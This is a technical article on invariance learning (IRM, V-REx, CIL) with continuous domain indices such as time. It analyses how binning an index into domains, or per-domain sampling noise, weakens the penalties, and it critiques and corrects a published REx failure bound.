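# Continuous domain indices for invariance learning over time and space

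## Environments, spurious features and an index that is a number

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples, each an input $x$ with a label $y$, and then applies the model to new inputs. The standard theory assumes that the new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. In practice they often do not, for example because a hospital buys another scanner, a bank's customers grow older, or a camera moves to another country. Such a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later applied to is called distribution shift.

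Shift does the most damage to a model that depends on a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but whose relation to the label changes with the circumstances. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates this with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach low training error by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a sandy beach. The shape of the animal is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same wherever the picture comes from.

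Invariance learning tries to make a model rely only on invariant features. Its methods compare data from several conditions and treat a relation that varies between them as suspect. They need a record of the conditions, but common practice tends to destroy it. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the handwritten digits in the NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions, and that the makers of the MNIST benchmark shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers.

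Most invariance methods require the conditions to be a short list of labelled groups, such as four hospitals. But the condition is often a number, such as a date, a patient's age, a latitude or the depth at which an underwater robot works. One can divide the number's range into intervals and treat each as a group. Methods for continuous domain indices use the number directly.

### A classifier with two features

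Take a classifier that sorts pictures of handwritten digits into two classes, $y=+1$ for the digits 5 to 9 and $y=-1$ for 0 to 4, with some noise in the labels. Every picture offers two features, which also take the values $+1$ and $-1$. The shape of the digit, $v$, agrees with the label 75% of the time in every year. The colour of the ink, $s$, agrees with the label with a probability that drifts over time:

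$$p_s(t) = 0.9 - 0.1\,t, \qquad t \text{ in years.}$$

Colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in year 0, 70% in year 2 and 10% in year 8. For simplicity, both classes are equally common in every year, and shape and colour are independent given the label. The training data cover years 0 to 2 evenly, and the test data come from year 8.

The numbers follow Colored MNIST, a synthetic benchmark by Arjovsky and colleagues. Colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in its two training environments, and 10% of the time in its test environment. In *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023), Lin, Zhou and colleagues later built a version with 1,000 domains, where colour's agreement with the label follows a straight line or a sine curve while shape's agreement stays at 75%.

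Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all training examples. Over the training years, colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time on average, more often than shape, so ERM relies on it heavily. With a linear score $f = av + bs$ and squared error, the best fit to the pooled data has $a \approx 0.35$ and $b \approx 0.49$. Because $b$ is larger, the classifier follows colour whenever the two features disagree, so it has the same accuracy as colour alone, 80% in training and 10% in year 8. A classifier that used only shape would get 75% in both.

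### Environments, featurizers and two kinds of invariance

An environment, or domain, is a condition under which data are collected, with its own joint distribution $P_e(x,y)$ of inputs and labels. In the example, each value of $t$ defines one environment. The risk of a model $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there, $R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_e[\ell(f(x), y)]$. Invariance methods split the model into a featurizer $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction, so that $f = w \circ \Phi$. These methods require $\Phi$ to be invariant, but the literature uses "invariant" for at least two different requirements.

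Marginal invariance means that the features have the same distribution at every value of the index:

$$P(\Phi(x) \mid t_1) = P(\Phi(x) \mid t_2) \ \text{ for all } t_1, t_2, \qquad \text{that is, } \Phi(x) \perp t.$$

Wang, He and Katabi (2020), in *Continuously Indexed Domain Adaptation*, adopt this requirement. Conditional invariance, which Lin and colleagues adopt, concerns the label instead. Given the features, the index carries no further information about it:

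$$P(y \mid \Phi(x), t) = P(y \mid \Phi(x)), \qquad \text{that is, } y \perp t \mid \Phi(x).$$

In the running example, let $\Phi$ pick out colour, the spurious feature. Since the classes are balanced, $P(s=+1 \mid t) = \tfrac12 p_s(t) + \tfrac12(1-p_s(t)) = \tfrac12$ in every year, so colour satisfies marginal invariance. It violates conditional invariance, because $P(y=+1 \mid s=+1, t) = p_s(t)$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

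Conversely, a feature's distribution can change while its relation to the label stays the same. Suppose that writers come to favour high digits, so that the share of pictures with $v=+1$ rises from 50% in year 0 to 80% in year 8, while each label still matches the shape 75% of the time. Then $P(y=+1 \mid v=+1, t)$ stays at 0.75, so shape satisfies conditional invariance. Strict marginal invariance would rule out shape, the one feature worth keeping. The share of positive labels also rises, from 50% to 65%, and a model whose features have a fixed distribution cannot track that rise. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) raises this objection to methods that match feature distributions.

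Even with balanced classes, marginal invariance is a poor guide here. Shape and colour each satisfy it alone, but the pair does not, because the rate at which they agree drops from 70% in year 0 to 60% in year 2. A learner that can keep only one feature and otherwise minimizes training error will keep colour.

### How IRM and REx use labelled groups

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, aims at conditional invariance. It looks for a featurizer on top of which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training environment:

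$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

For squared error and cross-entropy, the optimal classifier is a conditional expectation. The constraint therefore requires $\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h]$ to be the same in all environments, for every feature value $h$ that occurs in all of them. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) states the underlying invariance principle as follows: "Frame your question so its answer matches across situations." He also notes that, with cross-entropy and no restriction on the classifier, IRM reduces to requiring that label and environment be independent given the features. This is conditional invariance with a group label in place of $t$.

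The constraint contains an optimization problem of its own for each environment, which makes it expensive, and Arjovsky and colleagues replace it by a penalty in several steps. The obvious penalty is the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each environment. It behaves badly: as the weight on a spurious feature shrinks towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger coefficient, so the penalty jumps at exactly the point one wants to reach. Measuring how far $w$ violates the equations that define a least-squares optimum removes the jump. A loophole remains, since one can shrink the features, enlarge the classifier to match, and drive the penalty to zero without changing any prediction. Fixing the classifier at the number 1 closes it. The result is IRMv1, the form that people actually run:

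$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big( R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0} R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big).$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty. The gradient in an environment is zero when no small rescaling of the output would lower the risk there.

Risk extrapolation (REx) compares losses instead of classifiers. Krueger and colleagues reason that a model which leans on a spurious feature will do better in some environments than in others, and they penalize the difference. Their simpler variant, V-REx, adds to the total risk a multiple of the variance of the risks:

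$$\min_{\theta} \ \sum_{e} R_e(\theta) + \beta \,\mathrm{Var}\big(\{R_1(\theta), \dots, R_m(\theta)\}\big).$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is ERM. A large $\beta$ can raise the risk in the easiest environment, which Krueger and colleagues argue is sometimes necessary for good performance under shift.

Both penalties work on the running example if year 0 and year 2 are two labelled groups. For a linear score $av + bs$, the squared-error risk is $R_e = 1 - 2(0.5a + m_e b) + a^2 + b^2 + m_e ab$, where $m_e = 2p_s - 1$ is 0.8 in year 0 and 0.4 in year 2. The table compares three predictors.

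| Predictor | Risk, year 0 | Risk, year 2 | IRMv1 penalty, summed | Variance of risks | Risk, year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit, $0.35v + 0.49s$ | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.033 | 0.027 | 1.67 |
| Colour only, $0.6s$ | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.115 | 0.058 | 2.32 |
| Shape only, $0.5v$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

In year 8, the pooled fit does worse than a model that always outputs zero, which has a risk of 1. A model that uses only shape has a lower penalized training loss than the pooled fit once $\lambda$ exceeds about 13.5, or $\beta$ about 17. At any finite setting, models that give colour a little weight still do slightly better than shape alone, and this weight shrinks towards zero only as the penalty grows.

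In the limit, only the predictor that uses shape alone remains. The IRMv1 gradient vanishes in an environment when $a^2 + b^2 + m_e ab = 0.5a + m_e b$. Subtracting the equation for one year from that for the other leaves $b(a-1) = 0$. Since $a=1$ would require $b^2 = -0.5$, $b$ must be 0, and then $a$ is either 0.5 or 0. The risk term rules out $a=0$, which is the empty predictor. For V-REx, equal risks require $b(a-2)=0$. Setting $a=2$ gives a risk of at least 3, so the best predictor again has $b=0$ and uses shape alone.

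Two groups are enough here because the example is tiny. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if there are enough of them and they differ enough. The number needed grows with the dimension of the input. They have no such theorem for nonlinear models, though two environments were enough in their Colored MNIST experiment.

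The penalties are also weaker than the principle they stand for. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) shows that, for a binary classifier with the usual loss, IRMv1 requires only that one average involving the model's output equal another in each environment. Conditional invariance requires equality at every feature value, and because of this gap IRMv1 can fail even on simple problems. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) add in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the objectives refer to expected losses over whole distributions, which a learner can only estimate from samples. With many domains of a few examples each, the estimates are mostly noise and the penalties stop working.

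V-REx can penalize the correct predictor when noise levels differ between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues use a regression example with a cause $X_1$, a target $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$, and an effect $X_2 = Y + \text{noise}$, where the noise in $Y$ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Predicting $Y$ by $X_1$ is the right rule in both, but its risks are 10 and 20, so V-REx penalizes it, while the IRM constraint accepts it. Krueger and colleagues report that REx performs poorly on such tasks. They find that REx does better than IRM when the distribution of inputs shifts along with the spurious correlation.

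On Colored MNIST, the penalties have roughly the effect expected from the arithmetic. Arjovsky and colleagues report 87.4% training and 17.1% test accuracy for ERM, against 70.8% and 66.9% for IRM. The best an invariant model can do is 75%. Krueger and colleagues get 68.7% in the test environment with V-REx. These figures overstate the methods' performance because some of the results in that comparison came from tuning on the test set. When Krueger and colleagues instead used data from the training domains to choose settings in the DomainBed suite, ERM, IRM and V-REx all scored about 52% on its version of Colored MNIST. The three were also close on ordinary image benchmarks. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) still describes IRMv1 and its successors as frequently failing to beat a well-tuned ERM baseline, and Lopez-Paz, a co-author of the original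 IRM paper, calls the evidence for IRM's superiority limited.

### An index with order and distance

A continuous domain index is a real number, or a vector of numbers, attached to each example. The distance between two index values measures how similar their domains are. Wang and colleagues state this formally by placing the index values in a metric space, a set with a distance defined on it. If the index is age, patients aged 60 and 61 belong to closer domains than patients aged 20 and 80. Wang and colleagues also mention a vector index made up of age, blood pressure and activity level.

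Such an index typically has very many values, with little data at each. One dataset that Lin and colleagues use comes from the cloud servers of the payment company Alipay. Its index is the minute of the day, which gives 1,440 domains with 30 examples each. With precise timestamps, every example can have its own value, in which case the data from environment $e$ is a single observation.

Changing the group labels does not affect the IRMv1 sum or the variance of the risks in the formulas above, but shuffling the values of $t$ in the running example would hide the steady decline in colour, which is the most useful information the index provides.

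The index also differs from an ordinary input variable in how the learner uses it. In the method of Lin and colleagues, the prediction is $w(\Phi(x))$, so $t$ enters the training penalty but not the classifier and is not needed at test time. A classifier that received $t$ as an input could learn that colour is 90% reliable in year 0 and 70% reliable in year 2. This is accurate and useful within those years, but learning how colour's reliability changes is a different goal from ignoring colour, and predictions for year 8 would depend on how the model continues the trend. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since Wang and colleagues let the featurizer take the index as input while requiring its output to be independent of the index.

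### What the learner sees, and where the test lies

The difficulty of a problem with an index depends partly on what data the learner has before the test. In domain adaptation, the setting of Wang and colleagues, the learner has labelled examples from source domains and unlabelled inputs, with their index values, from the target domains where it will be tested. In domain generalization, the setting of IRM, REx and Lin and colleagues, the learner has no data from the test domains. Accuracies from the two settings are not comparable.

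In the running example, adaptation would give the learner unlabelled pictures from year 8. Shape and colour agree in only 30% of these pictures, compared with 70% in year 0, so the learner would at least know that something had changed.

The other distinction is between interpolation, which means testing on index values inside the range seen in training, and extrapolation, which means testing outside it. Lin and colleagues test the Alipay model on the hours from 10:00 to 15:00 and train it on the rest of the day, which is interpolation across a wide gap. They train a house-price model on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and test it on later ones, which is extrapolation.

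Krueger and colleagues use "extrapolation" slightly differently, to mean testing on distributions that are not mixtures of the training distributions. With a linear drift the two senses coincide. Year 1 is an even mixture of years 0 and 2, while year 8 is $-3$ times year 0 plus 4 times year 2, which is not a mixture because one weight is negative. The same weights apply to the risk, so using colour only gives $4 \times 0.88 - 3 \times 0.40 = 2.32$, as in the table. If the agreement of colour followed a sine curve instead, it might return to 80% in some later year. Testing on that year would be extrapolation in the index, but the test distribution would be a mixture of the training distributions.

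Because of the negative weight, guarding against the worst training environment is not enough. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the largest training risk, and so protects against mixtures of the training groups. In the example this amounts to fitting year 2, which gives weights of about 0.44 on shape and 0.31 on colour and a risk of 1.24 in year 8. REx equalizes the risks, which also protects against negative weights.

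### The assumption about the label

All of this rests on an assumption that Lin and colleagues state for the continuous case. The input is some unknown mixture of an invariant feature $x_v$ and a spurious feature $x_s$, and once $x_v$ is known, the index does not change the label:

$$y \perp t \mid x_v.$$

The assumption requires only that the relation between the invariant feature and the class stay the same over time. The feature and each class may still become more or less common.

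The constant reliability of shape is still an assumption, and data from the training years cannot establish it for later ones. In the unlabelled pictures from year 8, shape and colour agree 30% of the time. This could be because shape still matches the label in 75% of cases and colour now matches in only 10%, or because colour still matches in 90% of cases, as in year 0, and shape now matches in only 25%. Both explanations produce the same pictures in the same proportions. A learner can check that the reliability of shape did not change between years 0 and 2, which makes the first explanation more plausible, but extending this to year 8 requires the assumption.

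The assumption that the index does not affect the label directly is false where the rule linking features to label changes with time. Whether it is reasonable depends on how the label is defined as well as on the inputs. In the house-price data, Lin and colleagues label each house by whether its price is above the average for the same year. A label based on absolute price would depend on the general level of prices in each year, so their definition removes at least one way the index could affect the label directly.

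## What is lost when the index is cut into groups

The quickest way to use IRM or REx on dated examples is to bin them by date and treat each bin as an environment. A wide bin mixes examples from times when a spurious feature was more reliable and times when it was less so, and averaging over them hides the drift that would have shown the feature to be spurious. If the bins are narrow, each holds so few examples that the reliability measured in it is mostly chance.

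### Wide bins average the drift away

V-REx penalizes the variance of the risk across environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) generalizes this from a list of environments to a probability measure $\mu$ over them. For a continuous index the penalty becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}_t[R(t)] = \int \big(R(t) - \bar R\big)^2 \, d\mu(t), \qquad \bar R = \int R(t)\, d\mu(t).$$

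Binning replaces $R(t)$ by its average $R_b$ within each bin. By the law of total variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}_t[R(t)] = \mathrm{Var}_b[R_b] + \mathbb{E}_b\big[\mathrm{Var}(R(t) \mid t \in b)\big],$$

and a penalty on binned data contains only the first term on the right.

How much information grouping loses depends on the shape of the drift. Suppose ink colour varies with the seasons and agrees with the label at the rate $p_s(t) = 0.7 + 0.2\sin(2\pi t)$, with $t$ in years. A classifier that predicts from colour alone has error rate $1 - p_s(t)$, whose variance over the year is $0.2^2/2 = 0.02$. Grouping the data by year gives an average agreement of 0.7 in every group, so the measured variance between groups is 0, and ten years of data give ten environments in which colour looks perfectly stable.

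With two bins per year, the result depends on where the cuts fall. If they separate the high half of the cycle from the low half, the bin averages are 0.83 and 0.57 and the variance is 0.016. If the cuts move by three months, each bin contains half of the peak and half of the trough, both averages are 0.7, and the variance is 0 again. From three equal bins upwards the position of the cuts no longer matters, and $k$ bins per year give

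$$0.02 \left(\frac{\sin(\pi/k)}{\pi/k}\right)^2,$$

which is 0.016 for four bins and 0.019 for eight.

When the measured variance is zero, no penalty weight helps. In both of the badly placed bins, colour agrees with the label 70% of the time and shape 75% of the time. The best linear fit puts a weight of 0.44 on shape and 0.31 on colour. This fit is optimal in both bins and has the same risk in each, so the V-REx variance and the IRMv1 gradient are zero, and no increase in $\lambda$ or $\beta$ removes the weight on colour.

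Binning loses much less when the drift is steady. In the running example, where colour's reliability falls linearly from 0.9 to 0.7 over two years, $k$ equal bins keep a share $1 - 1/k^2$ of the variance, so two bins keep 75% and four keep 94%.

Short disturbances, by contrast, are mostly lost in coarse bins. Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time on every day of the year except one, when it agrees 10% of the time. The variance of this agreement rate across daily bins is about 0.0018. Monthly bins keep about 3% of that variance, because the bad day lowers its month's average only from 0.90 to 0.87. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) makes a related point about IRM's penalty, which uses the gradient averaged over a whole environment. Violations of invariance that are rare or confined to a small part of a large dataset barely change that average, so the penalty needs more examples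 to detect them.

Wide bins also leave few environments. The theorem for linear models by Arjovsky and colleagues requires more than $d - r + d/r$ training environments, where $d$ is the input dimension and $r$ the rank of the featurizer. With ten input dimensions and rank five, that means at least eight. The theorem also requires the environments to differ in enough directions, and finer bins don't always achieve this. If the joint distribution drifts in a straight line, every bin is a mixture of the same two end points. The vectors in the theorem's diversity condition are linear in the distribution, so they span at most two dimensions however many bins there are, but the condition requires more than $d - r = 5$.

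### Narrow bins add noise to the measured spread

Estimation causes the opposite problem. *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020), whose examples of domains include research centres and times, writes the V-REx penalty as the sample variance of the empirical risks. Each empirical risk contains sampling error, which contributes to the variance.

Let a bin hold $m$ examples, and let a feature agree with the label there at the true rate $p_b$. The measured rate is $\hat p_b = p_b + \varepsilon_b$, where the error $\varepsilon_b$ has mean zero and variance $p_b(1-p_b)/m$. Over $k$ bins, the expected variance of the measured rates is

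$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_b(\hat p_b)\big] = \mathrm{Var}_b(p_b) + \Big(1 - \frac1k\Big)\frac{\overline{p_b(1-p_b)}}{m},$$

where the bar is an average over bins. The factor $1 - 1/k$ is close to 1 when there are many bins. The same holds for any loss: $m$ examples per bin add roughly the variance of a single example's loss, divided by $m$, to the measured spread.

Coloured MNIST has 50,000 training images split between two environments. Colour is 90% reliable in one and 80% in the other, while shape is 75% reliable in both. With unlimited data, the spread is 0.0025 for colour and 0 for shape. The table shows the effect of cutting each environment at random into smaller domains, calculated from the formula rather than measured in an experiment. The last column gives the smallest $\beta$ at which the average error plus $\beta$ times the spread is lower for a rule that follows shape than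 for one that follows colour.

| Domains | Images per domain | Spread, colour | Spread, shape | $\beta$ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0000 | 40 |
| 256 | 195 | 0.0031 | 0.0010 | 46 |
| 1,024 | 49 | 0.0051 | 0.0038 | 82 |
| 2,000 | 25 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | none |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.0275 | 0.0375 | none |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.1275 | 0.1875 | none |

Below 25 images per domain, shape looks less stable than colour, even though shape is the feature the method should keep. This happens because the noise variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is smallest for the most reliable feature, and in the training data that feature is colour.

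With one image per domain, the measured spread of colour is $0.85 \times 0.15 = 0.1275$. This depends only on colour's average reliability, so shuffling the index would not change it. V-REx becomes ordinary training plus a penalty on the variance of the individual losses. The IRMv1 penalty no longer depends on the index either. For squared error, the gradient in a domain with a single example is $2f(x)(f(x) - y)$, which vanishes only if the output is zero or equals the training label exactly, so the penalty favours models that output zero or memorize the labels.

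A model that fits both features together fails earlier than the table suggests. Take a linear score $av + bs$ with squared error on the same data. As $\beta$ grows, both weights shrink towards zero, because smaller outputs mean less noise in the measured risks, and their ratio approaches

$$\frac{b}{a} \to \frac{4.2}{2 + 0.04\,m}.$$

With very large domains this is close to zero, and shape gets the larger weight. With fewer than 55 images per domain (more than about 900 domains), colour gets the larger weight even in the limit of an infinitely strong penalty, and weaker penalties favour colour more. At 1,024 domains and $\beta = 100$, both weights are about 0.08, whereas the correct weights are 0.5 on shape and 0 on colour.

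The effect on training is also visible in the gradient. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) writes the V-REx gradient as a sum over domains in which domain $e$ has the weight

$$\frac{1}{k}\big[\,2\beta\,(R_e - \bar R) + 1\,\big].$$

A domain's weight is negative if its risk is more than $1/(2\beta)$ below the average, and training then raises its loss. *Understanding Domain Generalization* describes this as potentially useful, since it could undo memorization that had lowered the risk in only one domain, and reports that the better models usually have a penalty weight $\beta$ above 100. At $\beta = 100$ the margin is 0.005. But with 49 images per domain, the measured error of the correct, shape-only rule varies between domains with a standard deviation of 0.062. About 47% of domains therefore fall more than 0.005 below the average by chance alone, and noise typically contributes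 about twelve times as much to a domain's weight as ordinary training does.

The best number of bins depends on the amount of data and the speed of the drift. For the seasonal example with $n$ examples spread over one year, $k$ bins hide about $0.066/k^2$ of colour's variance and add about $0.19\,k/n$ of noise. The sum is smallest at $k \approx (0.69\,n)^{1/3}$, which is about 33 bins for 50,000 examples and 5 for 200. Doubling the data raises the best number by only about a quarter. If the cycle repeated ten times within the same data, the best number would be nearly five times as large. The learner does not know the speed of the drift beforehand, and Lin and colleagues give this as their reason for not simply merging neighbouring domains.

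### The proposition that REx fails

Lin and colleagues turn the noise argument into a formal result about REx. The input consists of one invariant and one spurious feature, and the learner may only choose which features to keep. There are $n$ examples, divided equally among $|T|$ domains, so each domain has $m = n/|T|$. The proof rests on the following assumptions:

- The expected loss of the invariant feature is the same in every domain.
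- The expected loss of the spurious feature varies between domains as a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_R$.
- The loss of a single example deviates from its domain's expected loss by Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma_v$ for the invariant feature and $\sigma_s$ for the spurious one.
- $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_s$ are independent draws from one exponential distribution, whose rate is written $\kappa$ below.

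The proposition has two halves. If $n/|T| \to \infty$, REx prefers the invariant feature with probability approaching 1. But if

$$|T| \ge \frac{\sigma_R\sqrt n}{q},$$

REx prefers the spurious feature with probability at least 1/4. Here $q = \ln 2/\kappa$ is the value that $\sigma_v - \sigma_s$ exceeds with probability 1/4. In both halves, preference is judged by expected loss over the random draw of the data.

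The probability of 1/4 is therefore over draws of the two noise levels, not over datasets from the same source. If the invariant feature is the less noisy one, narrow domains make it look better, and REx does not fail in this sense however many domains there are.

The proof sketch is short. The measured risk in a domain misses the true risk by an error with variance $\sigma^2/m$. The penalty adds the squared errors over $|T|$ domains, which gives

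$$|T| \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{n/|T|} = \frac{|T|^2\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The real variation of the spurious feature contributes only $|T|\,\sigma_R^2$, which grows in proportion to the number of domains. The noise grows with the square of that number, so with enough domains it outweighs the real variation.

The two halves of the proposition contradict each other. Suppose there are $n^{3/4}$ domains, for example a million domains of 100 examples each when $n$ is a hundred million. The number of examples per domain, $n^{1/4}$, grows without limit, so the first half implies that the probability of success approaches 1. But for large $n$, $n^{3/4}$ exceeds any fixed multiple of $\sqrt n$, so the second half implies that the probability of failure is at least 1/4.

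The proof sketch sides with the first half. By its formula, REx prefers the spurious feature when

$$\frac{|T|^2(\sigma_v^2 - \sigma_s^2)}{n} > |T|\,\sigma_R^2, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad |T| > n\,\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_v^2 - \sigma_s^2}.$$

This threshold is proportional to $n$, so it corresponds to a fixed number of examples per domain. For coloured MNIST, with $\sigma_R^2 = 0.0025$, $\sigma_v^2 = 0.1875$ and $\sigma_s^2 = 0.125$, this number is 25, as in the table above.

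The square root comes from the full proof in the appendix. One line there has summed noise proportional to $\sigma|T|/\sqrt m$, where the sketch has $\sigma^2|T|/m$. Since $m = n/|T|$, the appendix's expression equals $\sigma|T|^{3/2}/\sqrt n$, but the next step has $\sigma|T|^2/\sqrt n$. The extra factor of $\sqrt{|T|}$ produces the threshold of $\sqrt n$. Without it, even the appendix's expression leads to a threshold proportional to $n$.

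The preprint that Lin and colleagues posted in October 2023 and the version they published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024 both have this problem and state the same bound. The published appendix describes the set-up more generally, as many domains with limited samples rather than one sample per domain, but keeps the step with the extra factor. The remark in the main text that REx can fail even when each domain has on the order of $\sqrt n$ samples also keeps this step.

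A corrected version follows from the sketch, though it is a repair and not something Lin and colleagues state. REx fails if $\sigma_v^2 > \sigma_s^2 + m\sigma_R^2$. This is certain to hold if $\sigma_v - \sigma_s > \sigma_R\sqrt m$, and the exponential assumption gives that event the probability $\tfrac12 e^{-\kappa\sigma_R\sqrt m}$. The chance of failure is therefore at least 1/4 when

$$|T| \ge n\left(\frac{\sigma_R}{q}\right)^2,$$

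which is the square of the published threshold. The chance is also at most $e^{-\kappa\sigma_R\sqrt m}$, so it vanishes as $m$ grows, as the first half of the proposition says. The calculation leaves out the average losses. If the spurious feature has the lower average loss in training, as it usually does, REx fails more often than this at a given penalty weight.

The main conclusion still holds after the correction. With one example per domain, the chance of failure does not fall as $n$ grows, so more data of the same kind does not help REx. The claim about domains of moderate size no longer holds. A dataset with a thousand domains of a thousand examples each is at the old $\sqrt n$ boundary, up to the constant, but by the corrected bound its domains are comfortably large enough unless the spurious feature's drift is tiny compared with the noise.

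### Cutting coloured MNIST into 1,024 domains

Lin and colleagues tested IRMv1 and REx on coloured MNIST, dividing the same 50,000 images from two original environments into 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 1,024 domains. For 1,024 domains, they gave each image from the first environment a random index from 1 to 512 and each image from the second a random index from 513 to 1,024, so each domain had about 50 images. The test accuracy of both methods fell as the number of domains rose, and ended near 50%, the accuracy of random guessing between two classes.

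At 1,024 domains the accuracies were as follows, against the ceiling of 75% for an invariant model.

| Method | Test accuracy at 1,024 domains |
|---|---|
| CIL | 67.2% |
| IRM Game | 58.3% |
| InvRat-EC | 57.3% |
| IB-IRM | 55.3% |
| IRMx | 52.4% |
| SIRM | 52.2% |
| REx | 51.7% |
| IRMv1 | 50.4% |
| IGA | 48.7% |
| BIRM | 47.2% |

All the methods except CIL, the paper's own method, compare domains with each other. CIL predicts the index from the features and checks whether knowing the label improves the prediction, so it can pool examples from all index values.

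A model that follows colour scores about 10% in the test environment, so an accuracy of 50% is a different failure. REx and IRMv1 had mostly stopped following colour but had learned little about shape. The shrinking weights in the linear calculation above are consistent with this, but the calculation does not predict the 50% accuracy, because a linear model at 1,024 domains would still lean slightly towards colour and score 10%.

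The design isolates the harm caused by small domains but provides little evidence about drift. Colour's reliability changes only once, between index values 512 and 513, and the images within each half are in random order, so the 1,024 domains contain no more variety than the original two. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly note that random subsets of one dataset are not diverse environments, because they follow the same distribution. The ideal binning for these data would be a single cut between 512 and 513, which a method that ignores order cannot find.

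The experiment cannot settle the threshold either. It varies the number of domains at one fixed $n$, but distinguishing a limit proportional to $\sqrt n$ from one proportional to $n$ would require varying $n$ too. Lin and colleagues also describe the index for CIL differently in the main text, as values spread uniformly from 0 to 1,000, so the competing methods may not have had exactly the same data. The table of accuracies has no standard deviations.

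Lin and colleagues' experiments with gradual drift are closer to the practical problem of choosing a bin width. One uses a synthetic dataset of 2,000 examples, with two invariant dimensions that are 90% reliable and twenty spurious dimensions whose reliability follows a line or a sine curve. They cut the index into between 2 and 100 equal bins and trained IRMv1 and REx on them. The figures are test accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs.

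| Bins | Examples per bin | IRMv1, linear | IRMv1, sine | REx, linear | REx, sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 53.1 | 66.2 | 39.7 | 59.8 |
| 4 | 500 | 55.4 | 69.9 | 55.8 | 64.1 |
| 5 | 400 | 39.4 | 56.0 | 50.8 | 65.2 |
| 8 | 250 | 47.9 | 59.0 | 46.5 | 68.2 |
| 16 | 125 | 30.7 | 56.9 | 44.1 | 67.8 |
| 50 | 40 | 27.3 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 61.2 |
| 100 | 20 | 25.9 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 63.3 |

ERM gets 25.3% with the linear drift and 36.2% with the sine. With 100 bins, IRMv1 loses nearly all of its gain over ERM, while REx keeps most of its own. The best number of bins is between four and eight in all four columns, but the results are noisy. IRMv1 drops 16 points from four bins to five under linear drift, and the standard deviations of those two entries are 7 and 12 points. Lin and colleagues' summary table gives REx's best result under linear drift as 46.5%, at eight bins, but their detailed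 results show 55.8% at four, so the summary understates how well binning did on these data.

On the version of coloured MNIST with 1,000 gradually changing domains, REx showed a similar but weaker pattern. Under sine drift it scored 54% to 55% with 2 to 16 bins, 48.7% with 100 and 42.2% with 1,000. Under linear drift it rose from 45.5% with two bins to 49.3% with eight, then fell to 41.9% with 1,000. IRMv1 stayed at about 50% for almost any number of bins. It learned nothing useful even with two, so its results can't be used to judge the effect of bin width.

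### Estimating the noise and subtracting it

The noise in the measured spread has a known form, so a learner can remove it on average. Arjovsky and colleagues do this for IRMv1 by computing the gradient on two separate batches from the same environment and multiplying the results. The errors in the batches are independent, so the expected product is the squared gradient with no added noise term. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) uses the same identity in its theoretical analysis, namely that $\mathbb{E}[X]^2 = \mathbb{E}[AB]$ when $A$ and $B$ are independent copies of $X$. It pairs the examples in each environment and multiplies within the pairs.

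In the running example, the gradient for a single example has mean 0 and variance 0.75 at the correct predictor $0.5v$. Squaring the average gradient of 49 examples gives an expected penalty of $0.75/49 \approx 0.015$, even though the penalty should be zero. Multiplying the average gradients of two independent batches gives an expected penalty of zero.

The same can be done for V-REx. Split every bin into two random halves, compute the risks $\hat R_b^{(1)}$ and $\hat R_b^{(2)}$, and replace the variance by the covariance between the halves:

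$$\frac1k \sum_b \big(\hat R_b^{(1)} - \bar R^{(1)}\big)\big(\hat R_b^{(2)} - \bar R^{(2)}\big).$$

Its expected value is the true variance of the risk between bins. For coloured MNIST with 1,024 domains, this is 0.0025 for colour and 0 for shape, as with unlimited data. The standard error of either estimate is about 0.00025, so the two features are easy to tell apart. Averaging over all ways of halving the bins, which is equivalent to subtracting the variance within each bin divided by $m$, reduces the standard error for shape to about 0.00017.

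This changes what the proposition and the splitting experiment imply, because at 1,024 domains the data contain ample evidence that colour is unstable. A bias in the ordinary V-REx penalty obscures that evidence, and a simple correction removes the bias. Lin and colleagues list training settings only for CIL, so it is unclear whether their IRMv1 runs used the two-batch estimate. If they did, the 50.4% must come from something other than bias, such as the remaining variance or overfitting.

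The correction becomes less precise as the bins shrink. With half-samples, the standard error is about $2\sigma^2/\sqrt{mn}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single example's loss. At two images per domain, the standard error is 0.0012 for shape, and colour's value of 0.0025 is no longer far from chance. With one image per domain, the sample can't be split in half, so this correction can't be computed.

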